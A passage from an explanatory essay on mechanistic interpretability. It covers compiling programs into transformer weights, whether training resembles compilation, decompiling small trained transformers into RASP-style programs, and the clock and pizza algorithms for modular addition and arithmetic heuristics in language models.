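The ALTA compiler turns the program into a list of rules and gives each rule one hidden unit in the feed-forward block. One rule, for example, sets the result to 1 if the position isn't done, its neighbour is done with a result of 1, and its own digit is 0. Tracr would instead build a table with an entry for every combination of the variables' values. A table for recognizing ten-letter words would need about 141 trillion entries, one for each possible string of ten letters, while a list of rules needs only one rule for each word in the dictionary.

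The network can also execute jumps if it can write down which line comes next. The word-RAM construction in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* gives each line of the program its own group of attention heads. All the groups fetch their data at every step, whereas an ordinary processor would fetch data only for the current line. A gate in the feed-forward block then passes on only the data for the line that the program counter selects.

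### Putting the machine in the weights

A transformer can also run programs that are given in its input rather than compiled into its weights. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that runs in a loop and receives both instructions and memory as input, which the paper compares to a punch card.

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a much faster system built at the company Percepta. Its weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that languages such as C can be compiled into. The transformer is small, with seven layers, vectors of 36 numbers and 18 attention heads. The network receives the program as part of its input text. A program that adds 3 and 5 has two instructions that supply the numbers, one that adds them and one that outputs the result. The network then writes a record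 of the run, in which 3, 5 and 8 appear in turn.

The network finds stored values by matching positions, the same method that allows exact lookups with attention. (The post prints the key as $(2j, j^2)$, but the lookup only works with $(2j, -j^2)$.) It finds its place in the program by adding up the moves it has made. Since each key has only two coordinates, the software can treat the keys as points in a plane and search their outer edge instead of comparing the query with every key. This makes runs of millions of steps practical, at more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor.

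Tzamos writes that the same tools could "in principle" compile a program directly into the weights, so that it would no longer have to be in the text. Percepta says its public code does this. The idea is old in computer science. If an interpreter will only run one program, we can work out in advance everything that depends on that program alone, and what remains is a compiled version of the program.

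Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, keeps both program and data in a matrix with 1,024 columns, of which 928 hold instructions and 64 hold data. Each forward pass through eight layers carries out one instruction and produces the matrix for the next pass:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1 | fetches the instruction that the program counter selects |
| 2 | reads the values the instruction needs |
| 3 | follows a pointer, if there is one |
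| 4 | subtracts one number from another |
| 5 | writes the result to memory |
| 6 and 7 | choose the next instruction |
| 8 | corrects small rounding errors |

All 22 kinds of instruction use the same subtraction step. To carry out `q = b` when b is 8, the network fetches the 8, subtracts 0 and writes 8 into the column for q. This replaces the old value of q, as it would in an ordinary computer. Loom overwrites a memory of fixed size, whereas Percepta's network can only add to its record. This difference is more important than the one Turkcan points out, that Loom's weights don't depend on the program, since that is also true of Percepta's interpreter.

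A compiler translates C programs into Loom's instructions, and the transformer interprets them, so Loom uses both compilation and interpretation. One of the compiled programs is a Sudoku solver of 284 instructions. In 111 tests, the transformer gave the same results as a conventional interpreter.

The source program can even be a trained network. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, trained a small network to write children's stories one character at a time, and compiled it into 40 extra layers of a larger language model. The larger model's number format represents every whole number exactly only up to 256, so they trained the small network to use small whole numbers and units that are either on or off. For a whole number $z$ and a threshold $\theta$, the expression

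$$\max(0, z - \theta + 1) - \max(0, z - \theta)$$

is 1 if $z$ is at least $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, so two units in the larger model can reproduce one unit in the small one. In runs of 300 characters, the compiled version wrote exactly the same text as the original.

An earlier system, QwenPU, compiled a processor into a language model's weights and ran a story-writing network on it as a program. It needed about 25,000 tokens of the larger model for each character of the story, compared with one for LM². This ratio doesn't measure how much faster compilation makes the same network, because the two systems use different story-writing networks. LM² also predicts text less well, at 1.145 bits per character compared with 0.894 (lower is better). QwenPU's processor can run any network that fits in its memory, but changing the story-writer in LM² requires compiling it again.

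| System | Program | Data | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr | weights | residual stream | transformer architecture |
| ALTA | weights of a repeated layer | residual stream | transformer architecture with a loop |
| Percepta's interpreter | input text | record that the network writes | weights |
| Loom | columns of a matrix | other columns of the same matrix | weights, run in a loop |
| LM² | weights of the added layers | characters and a table of earlier ones | architecture of the larger model |

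### What a working construction proves

Like the word-RAM theorems, these constructions prove that suitable weights exist but don't show that training will find them. Tomaso Poggio's lab concludes from its theoretical model that the transformer is a fully programmable computer. But being able to run a program doesn't mean that a transformer contains one. Lindner and colleagues claim only that training could in principle arrive at weights like those Tracr produces.

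Some evidence suggests that training can find such programs, at least with help. Weiss and colleagues wrote a RASP program that determines, for each token, how many different tokens occur as often as it does. They then trained a transformer to produce both the correct answers and the program's attention patterns. It reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention patterns closely matched the program's. This shows that gradient descent can learn the program when given its intermediate steps. Weiss and colleagues report that training sometimes finds the RASP solution to a task without this help.

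Shaw and colleagues also trained networks on the intermediate steps of known programs. The networks learned the intended algorithm in some cases but failed in others, partly because of how they represented positions.

Even perfect training on every intermediate step may leave some weights undetermined. Shaw and colleagues prove that if the training examples never use some part of a program, the compiled network has weights that can change freely without affecting any prediction on those examples. In the counting network, suppose no letter appears more than twice in the training texts. Then $a$ is always about 1/2 or 1/3, and $\max(0, \frac{1}{3} - a)$ is practically zero. Changing the weight on that unit from 6 to −10 would leave every count in the training texts correct, but a letter that appeared three times would get a count of about 1.7.

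### Weights as a binary

Compiled transformers show that weights can be a program in the strict sense. Olah makes a broader claim about ordinary trained networks, with these comparisons:

| Regular computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| reverse engineering | mechanistic interpretability |
| program binary | parameters (weights) |
| virtual machine, processor or interpreter | architecture |
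| program state or memory | activations |
| variable or memory location | neuron or feature direction |

Olah uses the comparison to argue that researchers must divide a network's activations into variables to understand it. Nobody can learn what a network does by trying every input, since MiniMax-M2's vocabulary allows more than $10^{106}$ different texts of just 20 tokens. A programmer studying an unfamiliar binary can't try every input either, but the code describes what the program does much more briefly than a list of its inputs and outputs would. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does.

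However, a weight only determines how strongly one activation affects another. It has no clear meaning until we know what those activations represent, just as the line `y = x + 5` means little unless we know what x and y stand for. A computer's memory is also too large to understand as a whole, but programmers can divide it into variables and study each one separately. Olah concludes that researchers must do the same with activations. An attention-only transformer is an exception, because researchers can describe most of its operations directly in terms of its inputs and outputs.

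This argument is persuasive, and it doesn't depend on where the weights came from. Someone studying hand-written machine code would also have to work out which memory cells hold which variables. So Olah could be right about how to study a network even if training is nothing like compilation.

Weights resemble a binary less closely. A processor can skip or repeat instructions, but an ordinary transformer applies its layers in the same order for every token, so its weights are more like the wiring of a circuit than a list of instructions.

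Olah's table also treats the architecture as the machine and the weights as the program, while in Loom and Percepta's interpreter the weights are the machine. These descriptions are compatible because an interpreter is itself a program. A language model that reads `b = 8`, `q = b`, `print q` and follows the assignments is interpreting those lines, whether we call its weights a program or a machine.

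### Training without a source program

Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* took the comparison further, describing training as compiling a dataset into a binary, the finished network. On this view, engineers now write datasets instead of source code. That describes the change in their work well, but a dataset determines the correct output only for the examples it contains, whereas a source program determines it for every input the program covers.

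For example, if the programs in a dataset each contain only one digit, a network that follows the assignments and one that favours any digit in the text both fit the data. When the line `c = 3` makes their answers differ, the dataset doesn't determine which network is the correct translation. In Shaw and colleagues' equation, there is no $I(P, x)$ to compare the network with when $x$ is outside the training data.

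If the source is defined as the dataset, architecture, training procedure and random starting weights together, it does determine the final network. But every result of training is then a correct compilation by definition, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. When ordinary software fails, a programmer can compare the binary with the source to find out whether the compiler made a mistake, but there is no such check for a network that outputs 3 when it should output 8.

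Training is closer to searching for a program that passes a set of tests than to compiling one. The dataset supplies the tests, and the search stops at weights that pass nearly all of them.

*Program-as-Weights* (2026) is an intermediate case. Its compiler turns a "fuzzy function" into a small set of weights, and a fixed model with 0.6 billion weights acts as the interpreter that runs them. The system matches a model with 32 billion weights on FuzzyBench while using about a fiftieth of the memory. It has something like a source, a target and a machine, but it has a benchmark score instead of a compiler's guarantee that the target does what the source specifies.

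Compilers can produce different binaries from the same source, depending on their settings. The common objection that training isn't compilation because many different sets of weights compute the same function is therefore weak. The undetermined weights in Shaw and colleagues' theorem are a more serious problem, because they allow networks that give the same outputs on all the training data to compute different functions. Programs that two correct compilers produce from the same source never differ on a result the source determines.

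Trained networks also lack a designed memory layout. Olah points out that programs usually store related bits together in bytes, partly because hardware handles bytes efficiently. Activation functions may have a similar effect on networks by encouraging a feature to line up with a single neuron, but many neurons still respond to several unrelated things.

Lindner and colleagues took networks that Tracr had compiled and used gradient descent to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, while keeping the other weights fixed. The compressed networks lost their tidy layout because they dropped features they didn't need and stored the less important ones in superposition. These networks had a source program and a known algorithm, so a confusing layout is not evidence that a network has neither.

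### Small weights and short programs

The best reply to the objection that training has no source program is that training may still be biased toward short programs. Many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, so a weight stays large only if it helps to reduce errors. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a connection between small weights and short programs for networks that run their layers in a loop.

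The Kolmogorov complexity of a function $f$, written $K(f)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it in some fixed programming language. Suppose every weight is a multiple of a small number $\delta$. Musat proves that, as $K(f)$ grows without limit,

$$\min_{\theta \text{ computes } f} \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

where $\|\theta\|_p^p$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, each raised to the power $p$, and the symbol $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. If all the nonzero weights have the smallest possible size, the left side is simply their number.

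One half of the proof turns a network into a program. We can describe a network by listing its nonzero weights and their locations. With $N$ such weights, each location takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, so the list takes about $N\log_2 N$ bits. The list and a short program that simulates the network together form a program for $f$, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest program for $f$. If $f$ has no short program, then any network that computes it must have many nonzero weights.

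The other half of the proof turns a program into a network. It encodes the program's bits in which entries of a large matrix are zero. A small circuit reads the matrix entry by entry and writes the program into the network's context, where another part of the network interprets it. The network is therefore an interpreter with a compressed program attached. A small total weight doesn't guarantee that a network has a separate direction for each variable, or that anyone could read its program.

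The formula also applies only in the limit. For a million-bit program, it gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, but storing the program with Musat's matrix size takes about 375,000. Musat's result is about the best possible weights and does not establish whether training finds them. It requires a looped network. For networks without loops, Musat cites a 2025 proof by Jacot that relates the size of the weights to the size of the smallest circuit that approximates the function.

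Within these limits, the result answers part of the objection about preserved meaning. Musat derives a bound on how often a network will be wrong on new inputs if it fits all its training examples. The bound depends on how large the weights are, not how many there are, and it shrinks as the number of examples grows. The bound is weaker than a compiler's guarantee because it allows some errors and covers only inputs drawn from the same source as the training data.

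A preference for short programs also doesn't ensure that a network learns the intended one. A rule for following assignments is much shorter than a table of answers to every possible program, so the preference favours the rule over memorization. But if every training program contains only one digit, "print the digit" is even shorter. Wu and colleagues' early models learned shortcuts like this.

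## Recovering programs from trained networks

A compiler turns a known program into weights. To find out whether ordinary training leaves a program in a network, researchers have to do the reverse, called decompilation, and turn the weights into something readable. They can make this easier by changing the network first. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) describes a modified transformer that people can convert into a program after training, but studying this network doesn't show what a standard transformer learns.

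In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues decompiled transformers that they had trained in the standard way. The networks were small versions of GPT-2 with one to four layers, and each learned a single task, such as copying or sorting a list.

### Rewriting a transformer line by line

The programs are written in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP. Each program begins with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold the token and the position number at each place in the text. Unlike in RASP, `select` gives each pair of positions a score, and `aggregate` uses softmax to turn the scores into weights, as real attention does. Other operations represent the feed-forward blocks, and `project` turns a variable into scores for the next token.

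The rewriting depends on the residual stream being a sum. Before the first layer, the vector at position $i$ is $x_i = E t_i + P p_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ are lists of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token or the position, and $E$ and $P$ hold the vectors for tokens and positions. An attention head compares $W_Q x_i$ with $W_K x_j$, and multiplying this out gives four terms. One of them is

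$$t_i^{T}\,(E^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K E)\,t_j$$

The matrix in brackets has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary, so it shows how strongly a 3 attends to a 4. The remaining terms compare tokens with positions, positions with tokens, and positions with positions. Each term becomes one `select` line. Shalizi's rotation of queries and keys leaves this product unchanged, so the rewriting removes one of the things that make raw weights hard to read.

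Later layers work in the same way, but the number of variables grows quickly because each head makes a new variable out of every existing one. In a network with four heads per layer, the number grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000, if the program also gives each input to a feed-forward block its own line. Each head in the fourth layer then needs 4 million lines, one for every pair of 2,000 variables, and the whole program has 16,201,616 lines.

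Layer normalization, the step that rescales the numbers before each block, makes it harder to recover a program. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Since the divisor depends on the whole vector, the network no longer treats the parts of the sum separately. Huang and colleagues assume that a fixed multiplier can replace the division with almost no effect on the output. They prove that if the replacement is exact, the program gives the same output as the network on every input. For a real network, they have to train the multipliers and check how closely the altered network matches the original.

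### Cutting the program down

A program of 16 million lines is no more readable than the weights, so Huang and colleagues look for the smallest part of it that still works. They attach an adjustable gate to each connection. Closing a gate replaces what flows through the connection with a constant, which carries no information about the input. Gradient descent adjusts the gates to close as many as possible while keeping the output close to the original network's. To avoid writing out all the lines, they start with connections between whole heads and blocks, then divide those that remain into finer ones.

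They then try to replace each remaining matrix with a simple one from a library, such as one that matches equal tokens, and each feed-forward function with a simple operation. This worked for about a third of the matrices and 19% of the functions. They simplify the other matrices and interpret the other functions by examining which inputs lead to which outputs.

Decompilation succeeds if the program gives the same answer as the network on at least 90% of inputs. One wrong token makes the whole answer a mismatch, so a program that reproduced each token with 99.9% reliability would match on only about 90% of 100-token answers.

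The constants, the multipliers and some of the feed-forward functions come from new training, so part of the finished program could in principle come from the method rather than the original network. This is less of a concern than with the unrestricted mappings of Sutter and colleagues, which could match random networks to any program, because a D-RASP program gets its structure from the network's weights. A more serious limit, which also applies to the XOR circuits of Méloux and colleagues, is that pruning shows which lines of the program are sufficient but not which ones the network relies on.

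### A program for copying

One network, with two layers and one head in each, learned to copy lists in which no token appears twice. It receives a start marker, the list and a separator, then writes the list again and finishes with an end marker. This is the program that Huang and colleagues recovered, without its special rules for the markers:

| Line | Program | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, k==q-1)` | selects the position before the current one |
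| 2 | `a1 = aggregate(s1, token)` | records the token at that position |
| 3 | `s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, k==q)` | selects the position whose recorded token equals the current token |
| 4 | `a2 = aggregate(s2, token)` | fetches the token at that position |
| 5 | `logits1 = project(a2)` | gives the fetched token a high score |
| 6 | `logits2 = project(bias)` | slightly favours the end marker |
| 7 | `prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)` | turns the scores into probabilities |

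With the list 1, 3, 4, 2, the run goes like this:

| Current token | What line 3 finds | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| separator | the 1, which follows the start marker | 1 |
| 1 | the 3, which follows the 1 | 3 |
| 3 | the 4, which follows the 3 | 4 |
| 4 | the 2, which follows the 4 | 2 |
| 2 | the separator, which line 5 ignores | end marker |

Line 1 uses location addressing and line 3 uses content addressing. The program's output matches the network's on 94% of inputs. If 3 appeared twice in the list, line 3 would find two positions and line 4 would blend their tokens.

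Another network learned to copy lists in which single tokens could repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens could not. At training step 3,300, it added two scores, one for each token of the pair, so that the position matching both scored highest. By the end of training, a feed-forward block was combining three tokens into one joint variable instead. The network was almost perfect at both stages, so its algorithm had changed with little effect on its behaviour.

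After writing a number, the sorting network attends most to the next larger one in the list and writes that. If the list is 10, 15, 4, 9 and it has just written 4, it writes 9 next. When no larger number remains, its attention spreads out, and a feed-forward block responds by producing the end marker. The program that Lindner and colleagues compiled instead works out each number's place in the sorted list.

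A fourth network learned which brackets may come next in a sequence nested at most four deep. It averages over the text to get the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. Because the start marker occurs exactly once, the nesting depth equals the opening share minus the closing share, divided by the start marker's share. The network allows another opening bracket only while the opening share exceeds the closing share by less than four times the start marker's share.

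### When decompilation succeeds

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They used 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule. For each one, they took the network that did best on longer inputs:

| Tasks | Result on longer inputs | Number | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | generalized | 8 | 8 |
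| Algorithmic | did not generalize | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | generalized | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | did not generalize | 3 | 0 |

The algorithmic tasks that failed were binary addition, copying lists with repeated tokens, and deciding whether the number of ones is even. On the last task, the best network got 93.9% of the short inputs right but only 63.2% of the longest, although both a shallow circuit and a simple loop can solve the task.

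The successful programs were much shorter than the full translations. Two networks that find the most frequent letter in a text had translations of 56 and 16,201,616 lines, and both shrank to the same three-line program. This program averages all the tokens to get each letter's share of the text, turns the shares into scores and applies softmax.

These results support an earlier conjecture that transformers generalize to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. But the networks that generalized weren't always the ones that could be decompiled. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks per task from different random starting weights. In the task of finding the majority digit in three interleaved lists, none of the ten generalized, yet two could be decompiled. In the task with unique pairs, all ten generalized but only seven could be decompiled.

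Every network that satisfies the assumption about layer normalization has a D-RASP program, so the existence of a program is not informative. The programs are informative because they are short, but the number of lines can be misleading because one line can contain a lot. The sorting program has five lines, but the first contains a matrix with more than 20,000 entries. The program counts as an explanation only because a person can describe that matrix in a sentence.

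### Circuits and programs

Most researchers who look inside transformers search for circuits instead. A circuit usually applies to one template. In a study of arithmetic, for example, the template might have four tokens: a number, an operator, another number and an equals sign. The circuit might include a head that moves information from the first token to the fourth, and a longer sum would need a new circuit.

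For the copying task, the token to fetch could be anywhere in the list, so a circuit would need connections from the last position to all the others, and more connections for each additional token. Lines 3 and 4 of the program cover all of these connections at once. Bakalova (2026), in a summary also called *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, adds that the method interprets the operations as it finds them, whereas a circuit only identifies the parts that matter.

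A program also leaves out where in the network each step happens. Ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter had seven different connection graphs after pruning, but all ten gave the same program. Leaving out the location is useful for comparing networks, but anyone who wants to change one still needs to know which attention head to change.

### Clocks and pizzas

Some networks implement a compact algorithm that is very different from a list of lookups. The best-known examples do modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, so 10 + 3 is 1 on a 12-hour clock.

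Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer had learned to do this with trigonometry. It represents each number as a point on a circle, so on a clock 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. It then adds the angles using the standard formulas

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

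The points for 10 and 3 are $(0.5, -0.866)$ and $(0, 1)$. The formulas give $(0.866, 0.5)$, the point at 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. The network scores every possible answer by how close its point is to this one.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add numbers modulo 59 and found a second algorithm. They named the original method the clock and the new one the pizza. The pizza also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. For 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, this midpoint is $(0.25, 0.067)$, at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, which is again 1. For some pairs, the midpoint's angle is off by 180 degrees, but doubling turns this difference into a full turn, so the answer is still correct.

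The pizza has a weakness. The closer the midpoint is to the centre, the weaker the signal, and two numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint exactly at the centre. If $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the score for a possible answer $c$ is

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The clock's score is the same without the first factor. On a 12-hour clock, the correct answer gets these scores:

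| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

Trained networks deal with this by arranging the numbers in a different order on each of several circles, so two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues limited one pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% when it used three.

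The weakness also shows which algorithm a network uses. After isolating a circle in that network, Zhong and colleagues found that the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network had fixed attention, so it couldn't use attention to multiply its inputs, as the clock requires. The pizza needs only absolute values, which two feed-forward units can compute as $|z| = \max(0, z) + \max(0, -z)$. The doubling can then use the approximation

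$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

This approximation is rough. At 15 degrees the left side is 0.71 and the right side is 0.87, and the trained networks use more terms. Zhong and colleagues had run the feed-forward block on every possible input and confirmed that it doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains that the block does this through a form of numerical integration, in which many units each contribute a small part of the total.

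The clock and the pizza count as one algorithm or two depending on how closely we look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 14, for example, only 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In one pizza network, a group of units that responds strongly to some number also responds to the numbers four above and four below it. This group narrows the answer to roughly every fourth number, and other groups with different spacings narrow it further. The clock network narrows the answer in the same way.

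A D-RASP program wouldn't show any of this. For the pizza network, the program would presumably average the two tokens, apply a function to the result and turn the output into scores. It would be short and correct, but all the arithmetic would be hidden inside the function. A person could understand it only if they already had the idea of a circle.

Most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained used neither algorithm in a recognizable form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task, and between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clear circles. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis.

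### How language models do arithmetic

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models answer questions such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps. The models were two versions of Llama-3 (8 and 70 billion weights), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J.

They used interchange interventions to find the parts of the network that matter for arithmetic. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feed-forward blocks in the upper half of the network produce the answer. This circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic questions, and about 200 neurons in each of those blocks are enough for correct answers.

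Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, when one of the numbers in the question falls within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to patterns like these, though a match required only a 60% overlap between the questions that activated the neuron and those that fitted the pattern.

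Neurons can produce the answer together even if none of them finds it alone. Suppose one neuron slightly raises the scores of results between 150 and 180, another does so for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 gets all three increases. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They also found it early in training, so it did not replace an earlier method.

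They conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorization. There are about half a million subtractions with numbers up to 1,000 and no negative result, so a few thousand neurons are far more compact than a table of answers. But the neurons are far less compact than the school method of subtracting digit by digit. About 45% of the important neurons for each operator matter only for that operator. One could call adding up the scores an algorithm, but describing it would require listing thousands of separate conditions.

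*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) found a more orderly version of the same idea in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths in parallel. One estimates that the sum is around 92. The other finds the last digit exactly, using the general rule that any number ending in 6 plus any number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Only 95 ends in 5 between 88 and 97, so the two paths together determine the answer without carrying a 1.

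In both studies, as in modular addition, the model combines partial clues that together leave only one answer. The clues in a clock or pizza network all follow from one formula, so they work equally well across the whole range of numbers, but separate heuristics can leave gaps where too few of them apply. Both studies examined sums that a model answers in one forward pass. A model that writes out its working can process one digit at a time, so it may follow the school method even if it doesn't use that method within a single pass.

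### What a failed decompilation means

Huang and colleagues attribute their failures on networks that don't generalize to the networks themselves, which probably contain no short program. Some of their evidence supports this. The method failed mainly because it couldn't replace layer normalization, but most of these networks also needed a large share of their connections when the researchers left it unchanged.

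The method may have failed on some networks only because the program had to reproduce their erratic answers to long inputs. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones, and tried to match them on short inputs only. The method could now decompile three of them, but not the other three. So the method can't simplify how some networks reach correct answers, while for others it finds a simple program that describes them only on short inputs.

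The method failed to decompile networks that generalized on five formal languages, and these failures are evidence of a limit in the method. One of the languages consists of brackets nested at most three deep. The method worked for depths of two, four and twelve, and the network for depth three was perfect on inputs of every length tested. That network probably has a program too, but one that uses the division in layer normalization, which the method removes before its search begins.

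Another of the five may have failed for the opposite reason. In that language, the last symbol other than a 2 must be a 0, and theory suggests that the kind of program linked to generalization can't express this rule. The network got a perfect score, but Huang and colleagues note that they didn't design especially hard test cases. The network may have learned only an approximation of the rule.

A failed decompilation is therefore weak evidence on its own, and stronger evidence when the network also fails on longer inputs. It also concerns only programs that are short when written in D-RASP with its library of simple operations. For example, a search only for matching tokens and neighbouring positions would miss the clock algorithm, even though that algorithm takes just a few lines of trigonometry.

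### From small networks to language models

A full translation of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, would need more than $10^{32}$ lines, by the same count that gives 16 million for a four-layer network. The pruning method avoids writing out all the lines, so this number doesn't rule out decompilation, but the pruned program would have to be short enough to read. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to have a simple program, because it has to deal with grammar, facts about the world and many other things at once. They suggest that it may contain small programs for particular tasks.

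The copying program is the best candidate. Catherine Olsson and colleagues described the same pair of steps in language models in 2022, where it is called an induction head. When the first half of an unusual name reappears in a text, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and predicts the second half. But language models seem to combine such mechanisms more than small networks do. The models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied used position, matching words and pointers together to answer a single question about a list.

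Sun and Toneva looked for shared procedures without trying to write them down. They used their test of whether two networks work alike to compare GPT-2 predicting ordinary text with GPT-2 naming parts of speech, such as "noun" or "verb". The score was 0.48 over all tokens. It was clearly higher when the next token was a closing bracket or sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar, but no higher for articles and prepositions. We would expect this if the model reused one grammatical procedure in several places, although the test doesn't identify the procedure or show whether it could be written as a short program.

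## Explaining a network by its task and training data

A whole language model probably has no program short enough to read, but people can often predict what it will write from what its training rewarded and what kind of text it learned from. This kind of explanation stays at Marr's computational level, and it may be enough for many purposes.

### Knowing Rome instead of transformers

In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, Caesar's wife begs him to stay at home, but he goes to the Senate, where the conspirators kill him. Suppose someone rewrites the scene so that he stays at home, and asks GPT-4 to continue the play. In the continuation, the conspirators might find another way to kill him, or he might live and the Roman Republic might survive. Knowing Shakespeare's plays, the English of his day and the politics of the late Republic helps someone predict what GPT-4 will write, explain it afterwards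 or reword the prompt to get a different continuation, but knowing how attention heads work hardly helps.

As training improves a model's predictions, they come closer to the real distribution of the text, so more of what there is to know about the model is also a fact about the text. Similarly, chess strategy is a better guide to the next move of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, than the details of its search method. But this applies only to particular prompts or positions, and finding out what transformers in general can learn still requires studying transformers.

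Marr's levels can support a similar conclusion. A network is useful because it takes on the structure of its training data, so someone who wants to know how it tells stories should ask an expert on stories. When ChatGPT retells a story with a different hero, the rest of the plot changes too, and it changes more if the hero is more unusual. One explanation is that the weights encode a hierarchy of whole stories, their segments and the sentences within them. An expert on stories can confirm that the plots are coherent, but not that the weights contain such a hierarchy.

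GPT-4 also learned from sample answers and from people's ratings of its replies, and this data may explain a given reply better than Shakespeare does. This changes which data we should study, but not the principle of explaining a network by its task and training data. A more serious problem is that training rewards good predictions on average, so a model can still behave strangely on rare inputs. Imagine a model that puts 99% of its probability on the meaningless token "Xf" whenever a text seems very unlikely to come from its training data. Nobody could predict this habit from knowing about the subjects of the training texts, such as Rome. If the model did this by mistake on one training token in 100,000, dividing the probability of the right token by 100, its average loss would rise by only about 0.00005.

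Real models have also got stuck repeating themselves, and have struggled with rhymes and puns because they read tokens instead of letters or sounds. We could count the division into tokens as part of the data, since the method is older than the transformer, but a Shakespeare scholar wouldn't know about it.

Still, knowing the training data can prevent mistakes about mechanism. If only the larger versions of GPT-2 can complete "The Eiffel Tower is in", the smaller ones may still have room for facts but have learned different ones. The tower's location is of little use for predicting ordinary web text, where it is much more useful to know which American football team Tom Brady plays for. A researcher who overlooked this might conclude that small models can't store facts.

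### Predicting mistakes from the task

The psychologist John Anderson turned this way of thinking into a method called rational analysis. A researcher first specifies the problem a system has to solve, which includes its goal, its environment and the limits on computation. The researcher then works out the ideal solution and uses it to predict where the system will do well or badly.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to language models. The goal is to predict the next word, the environment is internet text, and the limits come from the transformer. The paper compares this approach to explaining an animal's abilities by the problems its ancestors faced. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, store thousands of seeds and do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on stored food.

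The ideal way to predict text follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\;P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the input fits a possible output. The second, the prior, measures how common that output is in general. If a task has only one correct answer, the first factor should be zero for every other answer, and the prior shouldn't matter. But a trained network rarely estimates the first factor perfectly, so several answers remain possible and the prior helps determine which one the network gives.

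Suppose a model has to count the letters in a list and is unsure whether there are 29 or 30. Let the correct number fit the list three times as well as the other one, and let "30" be ten times as common in text as "29". (These numbers are invented for illustration.) Multiplying the two factors gives:

| Letters in the list | Score for 29 | Score for 30 | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
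| 30 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × 10 = 30 | 97% |
| 29 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 10 = 10 | 23% |
| 29, counted more accurately | 100 × 1 = 100 | 1 × 10 = 10 | 91% |

In the second row, the evidence favours the correct answer, but the prior still makes the common wrong answer more probable. In the third row, the correct number fits the list 100 times as well as the wrong one, which is enough to overcome the same prior. So the method predicts that better models will make fewer of these mistakes, and that their remaining wrong answers will still tend to be common ones.

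McCoy and colleagues claim only that a language model's behaviour should resemble that of a system that multiplies by a prior, not that the model itself does any such multiplication.

### Embers of autoregression

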